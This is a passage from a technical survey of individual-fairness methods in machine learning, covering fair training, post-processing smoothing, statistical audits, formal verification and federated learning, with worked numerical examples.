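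The drawback is that the auditor misses unfair treatment if one side of the comparison is absent from the data. Vargo and colleagues proved a bound in which the error from this restriction shrinks like *n*^(−1/(2*m*)), where *n* is the number of data points and *m* is the effective dimension of the data. Halving this error term takes 1,024 times as much data when *m* is 5. The metric may reduce *m* by ignoring variation tied to sensitive attributes.

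On *Adult*, fair boosting reached a balanced accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 84.4% for ordinary boosted trees. It raised gender and race consistency from 0.913 to 0.957, but spouse consistency barely changed, from 0.942 to 0.944. Ordinary boosted trees already had higher spouse consistency than a SenSR network, and their balanced accuracy was 5.5 points higher. The gain from fair boosting was clearer on data from 1,000 German bank customers, with age as the sensitive attribute. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the field for sex and marital status changed rose from 0.920 to 0.974, while balanced accuracy fell by less than one point. On the COMPAS data, fair boosting reached a consistency of 1.000 for both gender and race, and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.2%.

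Rankings need a different change, because a candidate's position depends on who else is on the list. *Individually Fair Ranking* (2021) therefore compares whole queries, each with its set of items, such as the candidates for a job. Its algorithm, SenSTIR, looks for a similar query *q′* on which the model's scores differ most from those for the original *q*, by maximising

½‖*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q′*)‖² − λ*d*(*q*, *q′*),

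where *d* is now a distance between queries. The update raises a measure of the ranking's usefulness, which replaces the classification loss, and lowers the difference in scores. The rest of the loop is the same as in SenSeI.

### Smoothing the scores of a finished model

A bank that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) uses only the model's scores and a graph that links similar people. The weight *W*ij of a link can come from a fair metric, in which case it falls with distance and is 0 beyond a threshold, or from a judge's yes/no answers about whether two people are similar (1 or 0).

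If ŷi is the model's score for person *i*, the new scores *f*i minimise

Σ (*f*i − ŷi)² + λ Σ *W*ij (*f*i − *f*j)²,

where the second sum counts each pair once. The first term keeps the scores close to the model's, and the second pulls linked people together. In matrix form the second sum is *f*ᵀ𝕃*f*. The matrix 𝕃, called the graph Laplacian, has each person's total link weight on the diagonal and −*W*ij elsewhere. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the solution

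*f* = (*I* + λ𝕃)⁻¹ ŷ.

Suppose the model scores three applicants at 0.8 (*a*), 0.4 (*b*) and 0.4 (*c*). A judge has linked *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, but not *a* with *c*. With λ = 1, the equations are

- 2*f*a − *f*b = 0.8
- −*f*a + 3*f*b − *f*c = 0.4
- −*f*b + 2*f*c = 0.4.

The solution is 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45. Applicant *c* has no link to *a* but still gains 0.05, because *b*'s score has risen. The average score is still 0.53, as it always is with this Laplacian. But *a* and *b*, whom the judge considers similar, remain 0.15 apart, because the method penalises differences without forbidding them. With λ = 10 the gap shrinks to about 0.025, and all three scores are close to the average.

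For large datasets, where inverting the matrix is too slow, the method updates the scores a few at a time:

*f*i = (ŷi + λ Σ *W*ij *f*j) / (1 + λ Σ *W*ij), summing over *j*.

The same formula applies to new applicants. If a fourth applicant has a score of 0.3 and a single link, to *a*, their new score is (0.3 + 0.65)/2 = 0.475, and the other applicants' scores don't change.

Petersen and colleagues also tried a strict alternative, which finds the closest scores that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair. They compared the two methods on the name-sentiment task from the SenSR experiments, with 663 words and 94 names. The strict version has about 286,000 constraints and took 7 minutes, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second. Smoothing also produced more similar scores for names at the same accuracy. At a setting with 95% accuracy, it violated none of the constraints between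 two names. Nearly all its violations involved words far apart under the metric. The strict version loses accuracy by limiting the differences between such words, which matter little for this task.

As the number of people grows and their neighbours get closer, the penalty provably approaches an average of how steeply the score changes relative to the fair metric. This is a local and average form of the Lipschitz condition. The proof uses the inverse of the matrix Σ, so it doesn't cover metrics like FACE's, whose matrix has no inverse because it ignores some directions completely. The Laplacian above also gives more weight to crowded regions, so it may do little for unusual people. A normalised version weights all regions equally, and it left a smaller race gap in the name test.

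On the toxicity task, the normalised version raised consistency from 0.614 to 0.844, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.3%. SenSeI scored lower on both, at 0.773 and 79.1%. On occupations, the normalised version reached a consistency of 0.988, against 0.977 for SenSeI, but its balanced accuracy was about one point lower. Petersen and colleagues caution that the methods aren't directly comparable, because smoothing could directly adjust the scores for the unlabelled test data, whereas SenSeI had to generalise from its training data.

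### Neighbourhood averages and diffusion

Zhao and Ng re-evaluated SenSR using the gap between a person's prediction and a weighted average of predictions over the neighbourhood. They also built a training penalty from this gap to encourage what they call local predictive consistency. The penalty is the average squared gap, multiplied by a weight λ and added to the usual loss.

A local Lipschitz condition limits the gap between a person's prediction and the weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. If the predictions for any two people within distance τ differ by at most *c* times the distance between them, then each neighbour's prediction is within *c*τ of the person's own, and so is any weighted average of those predictions. A small gap does not guarantee the Lipschitz condition, because positive and negative differences can cancel in the average.

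In return, the penalty gives each person a score, which a reviewer can use to find individual cases to examine. But someone with no neighbours gets a gap of 0, so the people who are hardest to compare appear to be treated perfectly fairly. A person's gap can also change when the comparison group changes, even if the prediction stays the same. Zhao and Ng therefore report how many people have neighbours, and they suggest using a fixed reference population for decisions about one person at a time.

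Their experiments show little advantage over the Laplacian penalty. On *Adult*, training with the Laplacian penalty gave a balanced accuracy of 73.5% and violations for 18.0% of people. Their own method gave almost the same results, even though the test measured exactly the gap that their method minimises. On several other datasets they found better accuracy at comparable levels of fairness, but they don't claim that their method is always better. A different neighbourhood measure, based on yes/no decisions instead of probabilities, often singled out different people, especially on the COMPAS data, so a reviewer's list of suspicious cases would depend heavily on the measure.

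In January 2026, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues proposed spreading information through a graph in steps, as heat spreads through metal. Each step brings the values of linked people closer to agreement, and in the limit the process reaches the nearest set of values that satisfies every link. They used sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics in which each link can have its own linear rule for what counts as agreement. The process can run on the features before training, inside a logistic regression, or on the finished scores.

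One method builds a separate graph for each fairness goal. For statistical parity, it adds an artificial node for each group and links that node to the group's members and to the other groups' nodes. For consistency, it links people to their nearest neighbours, and for the Lipschitz condition, it links all people within a fixed radius of each other. It then combines the graphs in a weighted sum.

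The results only partly match this design. Averaged over *Adult*, COMPAS and the German credit data, the nearest-neighbour graph cut the consistency error by 4.5 percentage points compared with ordinary logistic regression and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It also reduced the gap in approval rates by 13 points, compared with 11 for the graph built for parity. Combining those two graphs left the gap in approval rates practically unchanged. The fixed-radius graph barely affected the Lipschitz measure it was meant to improve. The study measured similarity by straight-line distance between features, not by a fair metric.

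### Asking a language model to treat similar questions alike

Users of a large language model often can't retrain it and may not see its scores. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote the Lipschitz condition into the prompt. They used 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and treated each pair of a question and one of its options as an input to classify as correct or incorrect.

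The surrounding program enforces only the procedure. It finds each question's nearest neighbour by comparing text embeddings and puts both questions in one prompt. If a question appears in several prompts and gets conflicting answers, the program prompts the model to review the pair and keeps the answer with the higher stated confidence.

The fairness condition is only an instruction in the prompt, and the model can ignore it. The model is told to identify the decisive clinical features, imagine a classifier that scores each option, and give similar inputs similar scores. It is also told to return only the letters of its final answers, so there are no scores to compare with a distance, and nobody can tell from the answers whether it followed the condition.

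Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, which rose from 68% to 84% with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025. They did not measure whether similar questions received similar scores, or whether answers changed with a patient's age, sex or race. Their only baseline was a standard prompt that asked one question at a time, so the gain could come from the second question, the advice to look for decisive features, or the review of conflicting answers. Some pairs were nearly the same question. In the closest pair, two patients had the same symptoms, test results and correct diagnosis, so work on one case could help with the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "not always stable".

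The study therefore provides evidence about exam performance but almost none about individual fairness. A suitable test would resemble Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment. It would change only the patient's race or sex and count how often the answer changes, with and without the instruction.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Information about similarity |
|---|---|---|
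| SenSeI | Training, including how outputs respond to small changes in the input | A metric for any two inputs |
| Fair boosting | Training, but only the losses on the training data | Distances between people in the training data |
| SenSTIR (ranking) | Training | A distance between queries |
| Local predictive consistency | Training | A graph of the people in the data |
| Graph diffusion | Features, training or scores, depending on the version | A graph, plus group membership for parity |
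| Laplacian smoothing | Scores only | A graph, from a metric or from yes/no judgements |
| Metric-fair prompting | Prompts only | Text embeddings to choose the pairs |

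## Guarantees for people outside the training data

A lender trains its model on past applicants and uses it on future ones. Most of the methods so far enforce or measure fairness on a sample, which does not by itself guarantee fairness for later applicants. The guarantee a lender can give them depends on what it knows about the metric and the model.

A model that satisfies the exact Lipschitz condition on a sample may not satisfy it on the population. If a model treats one person in 10,000 unfairly, a random sample of 1,000 people will include none of those people about 90% of the time, and the model will look perfectly fair on that sample.

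### Allowing a few violations

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relaxed the condition in two ways. A model *h* is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people *x* and *x′* drawn at random from the population,

P(|*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*)| > *d*(*x*, *x′*) + γ) ≤ α.

Every pair may exceed its limit by γ, and a share α of pairs may exceed it by more.

With α = 0.01, this guarantee allows a model that scores 995 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants at 0.8 and the other five at 0.1, because only 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or just under 1%, of random pairs combine one of the five with one of the 995. The mistreated group can be larger, up to 5% of all people, if each member is comparable to only a tenth of the population, because 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01.

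Rothblum and Yona also state the guarantee in terms of people rather than pairs. With α = 0.01, at most 10% of people can face violations with more than 10% of the population. If more people did, more than 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs would be in violation. This protects every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody thought of in advance, but it does not protect any particular individual.

### Why the relaxed condition carries over

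For a single fixed model, the share of violating pairs in a sample can be used to estimate the share in the population. Pairs that share a person are not independent, so Rothblum and Yona put each person in only one pair. A sample of 10,000 people then gives 5,000 independent pairs, and the share of violations among them is within about 2 percentage points of the population's share with 95% confidence.

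Training complicates this because the learner chooses the model after seeing the sample. The estimate must therefore be accurate for all candidate models at once, which is possible only if they are not too flexible. Rothblum and Yona measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the models in a class can match random noise. They prove that if a model is (α, γ)-fair on the sample, it is very probably (α + ε₁, γ + ε₂)-fair in the population when the sample size is proportional to 1/(ε₁²ε₂²), so halving both ε₁ and ε₂ takes 16 times as many people.

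The learner must also find an accurate model among the fair ones. Limiting the number of violations makes this hard, because the set of models that satisfy the limit is not convex. Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average excess, where a pair's excess is max(0, |*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*)| − *d*(*x*, *x′*)). If the average is at most αγ, at most a share α of pairs can exceed their limits by more than γ. For linear models this constraint is convex, and standard algorithms can handle it efficiently.

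The accuracy guarantee is weaker as a result. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the average excess may be at most 0.005. The learned model is then guaranteed to be about as accurate as the best linear model that meets a much stricter standard, for example exceeding the limit by more than 0.0025 on at most 0.25% of pairs. Every exactly fair linear model meets that standard. Rothblum and Yona have a similar result for logistic models, whose scores can rise more steeply, but the running time grows exponentially with the steepness allowed.

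### Why exact fairness can be computationally hard

Rothblum and Yona also constructed a task that is trivial without a fairness constraint and intractable with the exact one. In a simplified version, each person has *n* yes/no features, and the correct label depends only on the first. There are two possible metrics:

- Under the first metric, any two people are at distance 1, so the Lipschitz condition rules out nothing.
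- Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. All other pairs are at distance 1.

Under the second metric, an exactly fair model must give both counterparts the same score. If that score is *p*, its errors on the two are *p* and 1 − *p*, so its average error is always one half, which is no better than guessing.

If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), cryptographic methods can hide the counterparts so well that no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart, even when given a full description of the one in use. An efficient learner that is always exactly fair must therefore produce a useless model under both metrics, even though a model that outputs the first feature is exactly fair and always correct under the first metric.

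Approximate fairness avoids the problem because a random pair is almost never a pair of counterparts. With 30 features, the chance is about one in a billion, so a rule that outputs the first feature passes under both metrics. But under the second metric, this rule gives every person the opposite score from someone at distance 0. The relaxation makes learning efficient here by ignoring the pairs that individual fairness is meant to protect. Rothblum and Yona concede that the metrics in the proof are contrived, and exactly fair learning may be feasible for more natural ones.

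### When only some distances are known

Rothblum and Yona assume that the learner knows the whole metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume only that the learner can obtain distances for a random sample of pairs, for instance from a panel of experts. These distances may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Unlike Ilvento's method, theirs doesn't try to learn the metric, which may be too complex to learn.

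Their condition, metric multifairness, uses a collection *C* of comparison sets, each of which is a set of pairs of people. A model *f* satisfies it if, for every set *S* in *C*,

average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over *S* ≤ average of *d*(*x*, *x′*) over *S* + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If every single pair were a comparison set of its own, this would be the Lipschitz condition with a tolerance of τ. With larger sets, the condition covers only averages.

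A coarse collection of comparison sets can allow unfair models, as in this small example based on one in the paper. Group *P* has 80% strong borrowers and 20% weak ones, and group *Q* has the reverse. Borrowers of the same strength are at distance 0, and a strong and a weak borrower are at distance 1. The only comparison set contains all pairs with one person from each group, so the average distance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that gives everyone in *P* a score of 0.84 and everyone in *Q* a score of 0.16 has a gap of 0.68 for every pair, so it passes even with τ = 0. But it scores weak borrowers from *P* far above strong borrowers from *Q*.

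This model would fail on a second comparison set, with the strong borrowers of both groups, because the average distance there is 0 and the average gap is 0.68. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a rich collection of comparison sets, such as every set of pairs that a short decision tree can pick out, which can be chosen without knowing which sets contain similar people. If the average distance in some set is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of its pairs the gap exceeds the distance by no more than 0.2, but the remaining pairs have no such guarantee.

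The number of distances needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparison sets, and does not depend on how complicated the metric is. It is proportional to 1/τ² and to 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of sampled pairs that fall in the smallest set. With 1,000 sets, τ = 0.1, *s* = 0.01 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 100,000 distances before constants and minor factors. This is small compared with the number of pairs in a large population, but large for a panel of experts. A regulator can reduce the number by sampling more pairs from the small sets.

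Kim and colleagues proved that an algorithm must either see a number of distances at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of comparison sets or produce nearly useless predictions, so a small sample can't guarantee fairness over all large sets of pairs at once. Each training round searches for a comparison set that violates the fairness condition. If it finds one, it changes the model to reduce that violation; otherwise, it improves accuracy. The search is fast only for collections with enough structure, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm works for every collection. The paper has no experiments.

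### The generalisation bound for SenSR

SenSR trains against an auditor who edits a sample of people within a budget ε. Yurochkin and colleagues proved a bound on how far the worst-case loss on *n* people can be from the worst-case loss in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − *t*, the difference for every model in the class is at most

48*K*/√*n* + 48*LD*²/√(*n*ε) + *L*η*D*²/√ε + *M*√(ln(2/*t*)/(2*n*)).

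Here *K* measures the richness of the class of models, *D* is the largest distance between two people, and *M* is the largest possible loss. *L* limits how fast the loss changes with fair distance, and η*D*² is the largest error in any squared distance. The table gives values for a million people with *L* = *D* = *M* = 1, ε = 0.01, η = 0.01 and *t* = 0.05.

| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
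| 48*K*/√*n* | The learner can choose among many models | Depends on *K* |
| 48*LD*²/√(*n*ε) | The penalty λ on moving people depends on the sample | 0.48 |
| *L*η*D*²/√ε | The metric is wrong | 0.10 |
| *M*√(ln(2/*t*)/(2*n*)) | The sample may be unlucky | 0.001 |

The third term accounts for error in the metric. The auditor's objective subtracts λ for each unit of squared distance, and the best λ is never more than *L*/√ε. If every squared distance may be wrong by up to η*D*², the worst-case loss may therefore be wrong by up to η*D*² · *L*/√ε, which grows as the budget ε shrinks. More training data doesn't reduce this term, because it doesn't contain *n*, but better information about the metric does. With EXPLORE, for example, η shrinks as people label more pairs, provided that their answers follow its model.

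Yurochkin and colleagues conclude from the bound that if the class contains a model that is both fair and accurate, meaning its worst-case loss is low, then solving SenSR's training problem finds a model that is nearly as good. They also conclude that the difference between worst-case and ordinary loss on a sample is close to the difference in the population, so a developer can use the sample difference as a certificate of fairness.

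In practice the bound is too large to serve as a certificate. In the *Adult* experiment, the budget was 0.001 and there were about 36,000 training records. Even with *L* = *D* = 1, these values make the second term alone about 8, while no edit could change the loss on a person by more than 1.

The bound also assumes that the loss is Lipschitz with respect to the fair metric itself, which is a problem. If two people who differ only along a sensitive direction are at distance 0, their losses must be equal for every model in the class. Taken literally, the bound covers only classes of models that already ignore the sensitive directions, at least for the metrics that SenSR used in its experiments. Yurochkin and colleagues call the assumption standard and point out that the Lipschitz constant *L* may be very large, but any finite *L* still requires equal losses at distance 0.

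### A statistical test

A lender who already has a model can test it on new people instead of relying on a bound for the whole class of models. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) developed such a test in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*. For each person in an audit sample, the test follows the model's gradient for a fixed number of steps to a comparable input with a higher loss, then divides the new loss by the original one. A ratio of 1 means the search found no worse treatment.

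The null hypothesis is that the average ratio in the population is at most 1.25. Maity and colleagues took this figure from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the hypothesis if

average ratio − 1.645 × standard deviation / √*n* > 1.25.

Suppose the average is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 400 people the left side is 1.28 and the model fails, but with 100 people it is 1.15 and the model passes. The test limits the risk of rejecting a fair model but not of accepting an unfair one, so a model may pass only because the sample was small or the search was too short.

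On *Adult*, Maity and colleagues tested four kinds of model ten times each:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Average test statistic | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 |
| Project | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 |
| Reductions (group fairness) | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 |

The Reductions method nearly eliminated the gap in error rates between men and women but did worse than ordinary training on this test. The Project method's result may partly reflect an error in the metric, because Project deleted sensitive directions estimated from the training data while the auditor estimated them from the test data, and the two sets did not quite match. In a simulation, Maity and colleagues rotated the sensitive direction by 5 and 10 degrees. The test still accepted the fair models that put moderate weight on the relevant feature but began to reject those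 that put a lot of weight on it.

SenSR has a perfect record here, whereas Zhao and Ng found violations for half the people in their test set. But this test averages ratios of losses, with a tolerance of 25%, while Zhao and Ng compared predictions, with a tolerance of half a percentage point. Ratios can also exaggerate harmless changes. For example, if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the loss rises tenfold. A second version of the test, which compares error rates instead of losses, gave almost the same results on *Adult*.

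The test needs the model's gradients, so Maity and colleagues consider it most suitable for internal investigators.

### Proving that no violation exists

Verification covers every possible applicant instead of a sample. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, call two applicants similar if they differ on each feature by no more than that feature's threshold. For example, the threshold can be 0 for income and unlimited for race. A classifier is biased if any two similar applicants, real or hypothetical, get different decisions. The verifier searches for such a pair by solving an optimisation problem over all valid inputs, which requires knowing all the model's parameters.

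For linear models the verifier is exact, so given enough time it finds a biased pair or proves that none exists. John and colleagues also covered two kinds of kernel model, which can have curved decision boundaries. For these models a proof of no bias is still reliable, but the verifier may end without a proof or a biased pair, as it did for polynomial models on *Adult*.

On German credit data with 20 features, the verifier took 229 seconds to prove that a linear model's predictions never depended on the field for sex and marital status. For another linear model, it found a biased pair in about the same time. Random testing with 50,000 samples had found no such pair for this model, so passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness.

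The proof for the first model is less impressive than it sounds, because John and colleagues had set the field to 0 throughout the training data. Nothing in training pushed the model to give the field any weight, and a linear model's output doesn't depend on a field with no weight. The same precaution failed for a kernel model on *Adult* that scores people by their closeness to training examples. Those examples all had a race value of 0, so a person with any other value was further from all of them, and the verifier found a pair whose decisions differed. In all these experiments, the people in a pair had to be identical in every other feature, so the proofs don't cover proxies.

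Later verifiers handle neural networks. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) divides the possible inputs into regions and, for each region, removes the parts of the network that have no effect there. A solver for logical and arithmetic constraints then searches the region for a proof of fairness or a counterexample. Zhang and Sun start training from a network already proved fair, and they obtained such proofs on every dataset they tried. Their results suggest that trained networks are harder to verify.

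### Smoothed models and certified representations

Verification checks a model without changing it, whereas Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, change the model so that it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. They use randomised smoothing, a technique from research on adversarial attacks, which replaces a person's score with the average score over many randomly altered copies of their features. If two people are close, the distributions of their altered copies overlap almost completely, so their averages are similar whatever scores the original model gives.

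Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature limits the difference between two people's smoothed scores to about 0.4/σ times the straight-line distance between them. A σ of 0.4 therefore guarantees *L* = 1 for any model with scores between 0 and 1. A weighted metric needs more noise in features with little weight, and a feature with no weight would need infinite noise, so the designer has to delete it. The guarantee applies to the exact average over the noise, which a lender can only estimate. An estimate from 10,000 noisy copies is within 0.014 of the exact value with 95% confidence.

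Yeom and Fredrikson also start with a given model, rather than a metric, and look for the smallest metric under which the model is fair. If a linear model subtracts 0.06 from the scores of Black applicants, this metric places a Black applicant 0.06 away from an otherwise identical applicant of another race. A reviewer can then judge whether that distance is justified.

Ruoss and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the work between two parties. A data producer learns a representation of people and proves, for a given person, that everyone similar to them lies within ε of them in each coordinate. A data consumer then proves that its classifier makes the same decision throughout that region. For a linear classifier with weights 0.6 and −0.3 and an ε of 0.1, a similar person's score can differ by at most 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.09, so an applicant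 0.2 above the cutoff gets a certificate and one 0.05 above it does not. The certificates are for individual people, including new applicants, so a lender could refer anyone without one to a human. They tested the method on five real datasets.

### Verdicts that depend on the threshold

Every audit needs a tolerance, such as the 1.25 in the statistical test. Ding, Zang and colleagues showed in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (June 2026) how the choice of tolerance can distort comparisons between methods. They studied networks that make several predictions, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay, from one shared internal representation. Their bias measure is the average amount by which the gap between two scores exceeds a similarity threshold δ.

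According to Ding and colleagues, auditors commonly derive the threshold δ from distances within each model's own representation. A model that spreads its representations further apart then gets a more lenient threshold. Suppose every pair has a gap of 0.30 under model A and 0.40 under model B, and the models' thresholds are 0.25 and 0.42. A has a bias of 0.05 and B has none, although B's gaps are larger. With a shared threshold of 0.25, A's bias is still 0.05, but B's is 0.15.

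On the intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database, the thresholds derived in this way ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 across four training methods, a factor of 1.51. On eICU, a second hospital database, using a shared threshold moved one method from last of seven to first. That method's bias was 0.300 and the runner-up's was 0.307, but each varied by about 0.007 across three runs, so the order at the top is uncertain even with a shared threshold.

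Ding and colleagues also proved that changing δ changes a method's bias by at most the same amount. The ranking of two methods therefore can't reverse if the difference between their biases under the shared threshold is larger than the sum of the two changes in δ. On MIMIC-III, one method's own threshold was 0.14 above the shared one, but its bias differed from that of Ding and colleagues' method by only 0.015, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the ranking of that pair.

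The audit draws patients at random and compares one patient's score on one task with another patient's score on a different task, without checking that the two patients are similar. Its bias figures therefore do not show whether similar patients get similar predictions, which is what individual fairness in the 2012 sense requires. But an audit of similar people would have the same problem with its threshold if the tolerance came from the model under audit.

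The proposed fix is to choose one δ for each dataset from reference data before comparing methods, then use that δ and the same sampled pairs for every method. Auditors would still report each model's own threshold, but only to show how far the models' scales differ. Sharing δ makes the comparison fair to the methods but doesn't settle which δ is right. On MIMIC-III, raising the shared threshold from 0.15 to 0.45 cut the best method's bias from 0.283 to 0.093 with no change to the model. Ding and colleagues leave the choice of reference data, and thus of δ, to people who know the field.

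## What changes when the data is split among clients

Most of the methods and audits so far assume that one party can see any two people's records. In federated learning, each client sees only its own. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that individual fairness in this setting would mean giving similar predictions to two patients with similar medical histories, even if they are at different hospitals.

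### Pairs that no client can see

Suppose two hospitals each train their own model to predict a patient's risk of complications, and each model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with *L* = 1. A patient at hospital A gets a score of 0.8, and a nearly identical patient at hospital B, 0.05 away, gets 0.3. The gap of 0.5 is ten times the limit of 0.05, but neither hospital can find it, because each holds only one of the two records.

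In a large federation, most pairs of individuals are split between two clients. For example, ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each have about 50 million pairs of patients, and 90% of those pairs are split between two hospitals.

The hospitals can still limit such gaps without comparing patients. Let *f*A and *f*B be the two models, *x* a patient at A and *y* a patient at B. Then

|*f*A(*x*) − *f*B(*y*)| ≤ |*f*A(*x*) − *f*A(*y*)| + |*f*A(*y*) − *f*B(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + |*f*A(*y*) − *f*B(*y*)|.

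This bound follows from the triangle inequality, though it is not a published result. A pair can exceed its limit by at most the difference between the two models' predictions for the same patient. In the example, A's model must give B's patient at least 0.75, which is 0.45 more than B's model does. Hospital B can measure this difference by running A's model on its own patients, so the hospitals have to exchange models but not records. The bound requires A's model to satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every possible patient, not just those at A.

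A single shared model removes the disagreement, but local checks can still miss violations. Suppose the distance between two patients is the difference in their illness severity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hospital A treats only patients at 0.525 or above, and Hospital B only patients at 0.475 or below. If a shared model gives 0.8 to everyone above 0.5 and 0.3 to everyone else, all patients within the same hospital get the same score. But a patient at 0.525 in Hospital A and one at 0.475 in Hospital B are only 0.05 apart, and their scores differ by 0.5. According to the survey, similarity between different clients' patients is also hard to measure when the clients' features don't overlap.

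The same problem arises outside fairness research. *FedNE* (2024) concerns a technique that maps data by placing similar points close together. Its loss is a sum over pairs of points, so it does not split into one term per client, and the distances between points on different clients are unknown. The fairness linear program, Laplacian smoothing and fair boosting also depend on pairs of real records. If each hospital runs them separately, a patient whose only similar patients are at other hospitals gets no correction. SenSR and SenSeI avoid this problem because they can construct the comparable input.

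### Averaging predictions and averaging parameters

Averaging the predictions of several models preserves the Lipschitz condition. If every client's model *f*k satisfies it with the same metric and the same *L*, and the weights *w*k add up to 1, then

|Σ *w*k *f*k(*x*) − Σ *w*k *f*k(*y*)| ≤ Σ *w*k |*f*k(*x*) − *f*k(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose A's model gives the two patients 0.80 and 0.78, and B's model gives them 0.33 and 0.30. With equal weights, their averages are 0.565 and 0.54, which differ by 0.025 and so are within the limit of 0.05. But the weights must be the same for everyone. If each hospital gives its own model a weight of 0.9, A's patient gets 0.753 and B's gets 0.348. They differ by 0.405, compared with 0.50 when each hospital uses only its own model.

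Averaging the clients' scores requires running every client's model for each prediction, which is feasible for ten hospitals but not for a million phones. FedAvg averages the models' parameters instead. For models with a linear score, this gives the same result as averaging the scores, but for neural networks it usually doesn't.

One reason is that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) notes that a layer with *n* hidden units has *n*! equivalent orderings, and that two networks trained on similar data will very probably end up with different orderings. Averaging their parameters then mixes units that have different functions.

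A small constructed example shows how this can destroy fairness. Two networks each have two hidden units and take two inputs, a severity *v* between 0 and 1 and a sensitive attribute *s* that is either 0 or 1. Each hidden unit outputs its input if that input is positive, and 0 otherwise.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Weights on the two units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | *v* | *s* | 1 and 0 | *v* |
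| Hospital B | *s* | *v* | 0 and 1 | *v* |
| Average of the parameters | *v*/2 + *s*/2 | *v*/2 + *s*/2 | ½ and ½ | *v*/2 + *s*/2 |

Both hospitals' networks ignore the sensitive attribute, but the averaged network gives two equally ill patients scores that differ by 0.5 if their sensitive attributes differ. The distance between these patients is 0, so the averaged network violates the Lipschitz condition for every *L*.

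*Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* recommends matching the clients' units before averaging them. FedAvg starts every client from the same model, which makes mismatched units less likely but does not guarantee that the average is fair. The server therefore has to arrange a fairness check of the averaged model, even if every client has already checked its own.

### Running SenSR across clients

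SenSR's training problem carries over to federated learning more easily, because its dual contains an average over people, and an overall average is a weighted sum of the clients' averages. If client *k* holds a share *w*k of the records, the worst-case loss within a budget ε is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λε + Σ *w*k × (client *k*'s average of max over *x′* of [ℓ(*x′*, *y*) − λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)²]).

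The clients have only the model and the number λ in common. Yurochkin and colleagues wrote their algorithm for a single dataset. The following federated version is a derivation from it, not a published method:

1. The server sends the current model and λ to every client.
2. Each client draws a batch of its own people and searches for the worst comparable input for each of them.
3. Each client returns the gradient of the loss on these edited inputs, and one more number, the average squared distance of the edits.
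4. The server takes weighted averages of the gradients and the distances. It uses the first to update the model and the second to adjust λ, as in ordinary SenSR.

Suppose one hospital has 900 records and an average cost of 0.002, and another has 100 records and an average cost of 0.092. The overall cost is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.092 = 0.011, just above a budget of 0.01, so λ rises slightly. If the clients take one step per round, the updates are the same as those SenSR would make using the same people from a pooled dataset. If they take several steps between rounds, as in FedAvg, the updates no longer match exactly.

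The most similar published method is WAFL (Wasserstein distributionally robust federated learning), which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*. Its dual also splits by client. But WAFL measures edits by Euclidean distance and also lets the auditor change labels for a penalty, so it protects against general changes in the data, not specifically against unfairness.

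WAFL also fixes λ in advance instead of adjusting it to a budget. If λ is large enough, the search for each worst input has a single solution, and simple algorithms find it quickly. This guarantee requires a transport cost that rises in every direction. A fair metric that ignores sensitive directions, as SenSR's does, has zero transport cost along them. No value of λ then guarantees a single solution, so WAFL's convergence proof does not cover SenSR.

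Nguyen and colleagues tested accuracy, not fairness. In one experiment, an adversarial attack altered the test images of up to 80% of the clients. At 80%, WAFL still classified nearly 45% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object, and outperformed every method they compared it with. Methods that trained on altered images came closest, while methods that only changed the clients' weights did much worse. This is unsurprising because the attack resembled the edits the better methods had trained on.

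### One budget or several

When clients share a budget, the auditor can use almost all of it on one client. For example, suppose two hospitals of equal size share a budget of 0.01. For every unit the auditor moves a patient's relevant features, the patient's loss rises by 2 at hospital A and by 0.2 at hospital B. Moving a patient by *t* counts as *t*² against the budget, so the auditor does best by moving A's patients ten times as far as B's.

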